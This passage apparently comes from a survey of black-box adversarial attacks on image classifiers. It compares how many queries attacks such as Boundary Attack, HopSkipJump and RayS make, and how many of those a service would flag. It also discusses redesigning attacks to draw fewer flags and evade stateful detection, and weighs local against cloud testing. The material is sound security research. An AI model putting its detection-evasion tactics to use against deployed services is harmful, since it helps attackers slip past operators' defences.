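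In one evaluation of five label-only attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, which treated each photograph's own class as banned, at least half of every attack's queries were flagged. Under the ℓ2 norm, the Boundary Attack made 4,555 queries, 84% of them flagged, and HopSkipJump made 1,752, 54% of them flagged. Ranking the attacks by flagged queries gave the same order as ranking them by total queries.

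Two attacks that make the same number of queries could still differ widely in cost. Suppose each makes 1,000 queries, with 84% flagged for one and 54% for the other. If every query costs c_0 and each flagged query adds c_flagged, which is 100 times c_0, the attacks cost 85,000 and 55,000 times c_0.

Attackers can also reduce their flagged queries by making more unflagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned some attacks to approach the banned class from the harmless side in small steps, so that a measurement can end with a single flagged query. For RayS, this cut flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5, while unflagged queries rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4. The stealthiest version of HopSkipJump cut flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and made 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. That version helps an attacker only if a flagged query is roughly 1,000 times as damaging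 to them as an unflagged one.

*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that such attacks can send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and argues for minimising the total cost instead. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

None of these figures covers prior-guided attacks with score feedback, but some consequences follow from the definition. An untargeted attack of this kind starts from the banned picture and stops at its first success, so every earlier query is flagged. Two such attacks with equal query counts would therefore draw the same number of flags, while a label-only attack with the same count could draw about half as many. A transferred image that succeeds on the first query draws no flags, but MCG also queries the unaltered picture, which the service would flag. Set-up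 queries could consist largely of harmless pictures, so 1,000 of them might draw fewer flags than 100 queries made while attacking a banned one.

A service can also look for suspiciously similar queries, whatever class the classifier assigns them. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) detected query sequences from SimBA, Square Attack and two label-only attacks with true-positive rates of up to 100% and false-positive rates of at most 6%. An attack that needs only two or three queries would presumably be much harder to detect this way.

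### The case for local tests

Local tests make large comparisons affordable. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 in BlackboxBench, Square Attack averaged 217 queries per image with failures included, or over two million for 10,000 images. That one leaderboard entry would cost more than $2,000 at cloud prices and take over 12 days at half a second per query. Other researchers might also be unable to repeat a cloud test, because a provider can replace its model at any time.

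A local test also suits a developer who wants to measure a model's worst-case performance. Debenedetti and colleagues note that researchers use label-only attacks to test models they fully control when gradients are hard to compute. The tester doesn't risk account suspension and can reasonably assume that an attacker knows the input size, since many classifiers use one of a few standard sizes. If a model withstands attacks that skip image encoding, JPEG compression is unlikely to make it easier to fool.

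That defence is weaker when the purpose is to rank attacks, because the generous assumptions seem to have helped Bandits more than Square Attack. Researchers can correct this without paying for a commercial service by running the local model behind ordinary image decoding and resizing, as DeepAPI does. Claims about commercial models still need tests like those of Mao and colleagues, because a local copy can't reproduce a provider's private training data.
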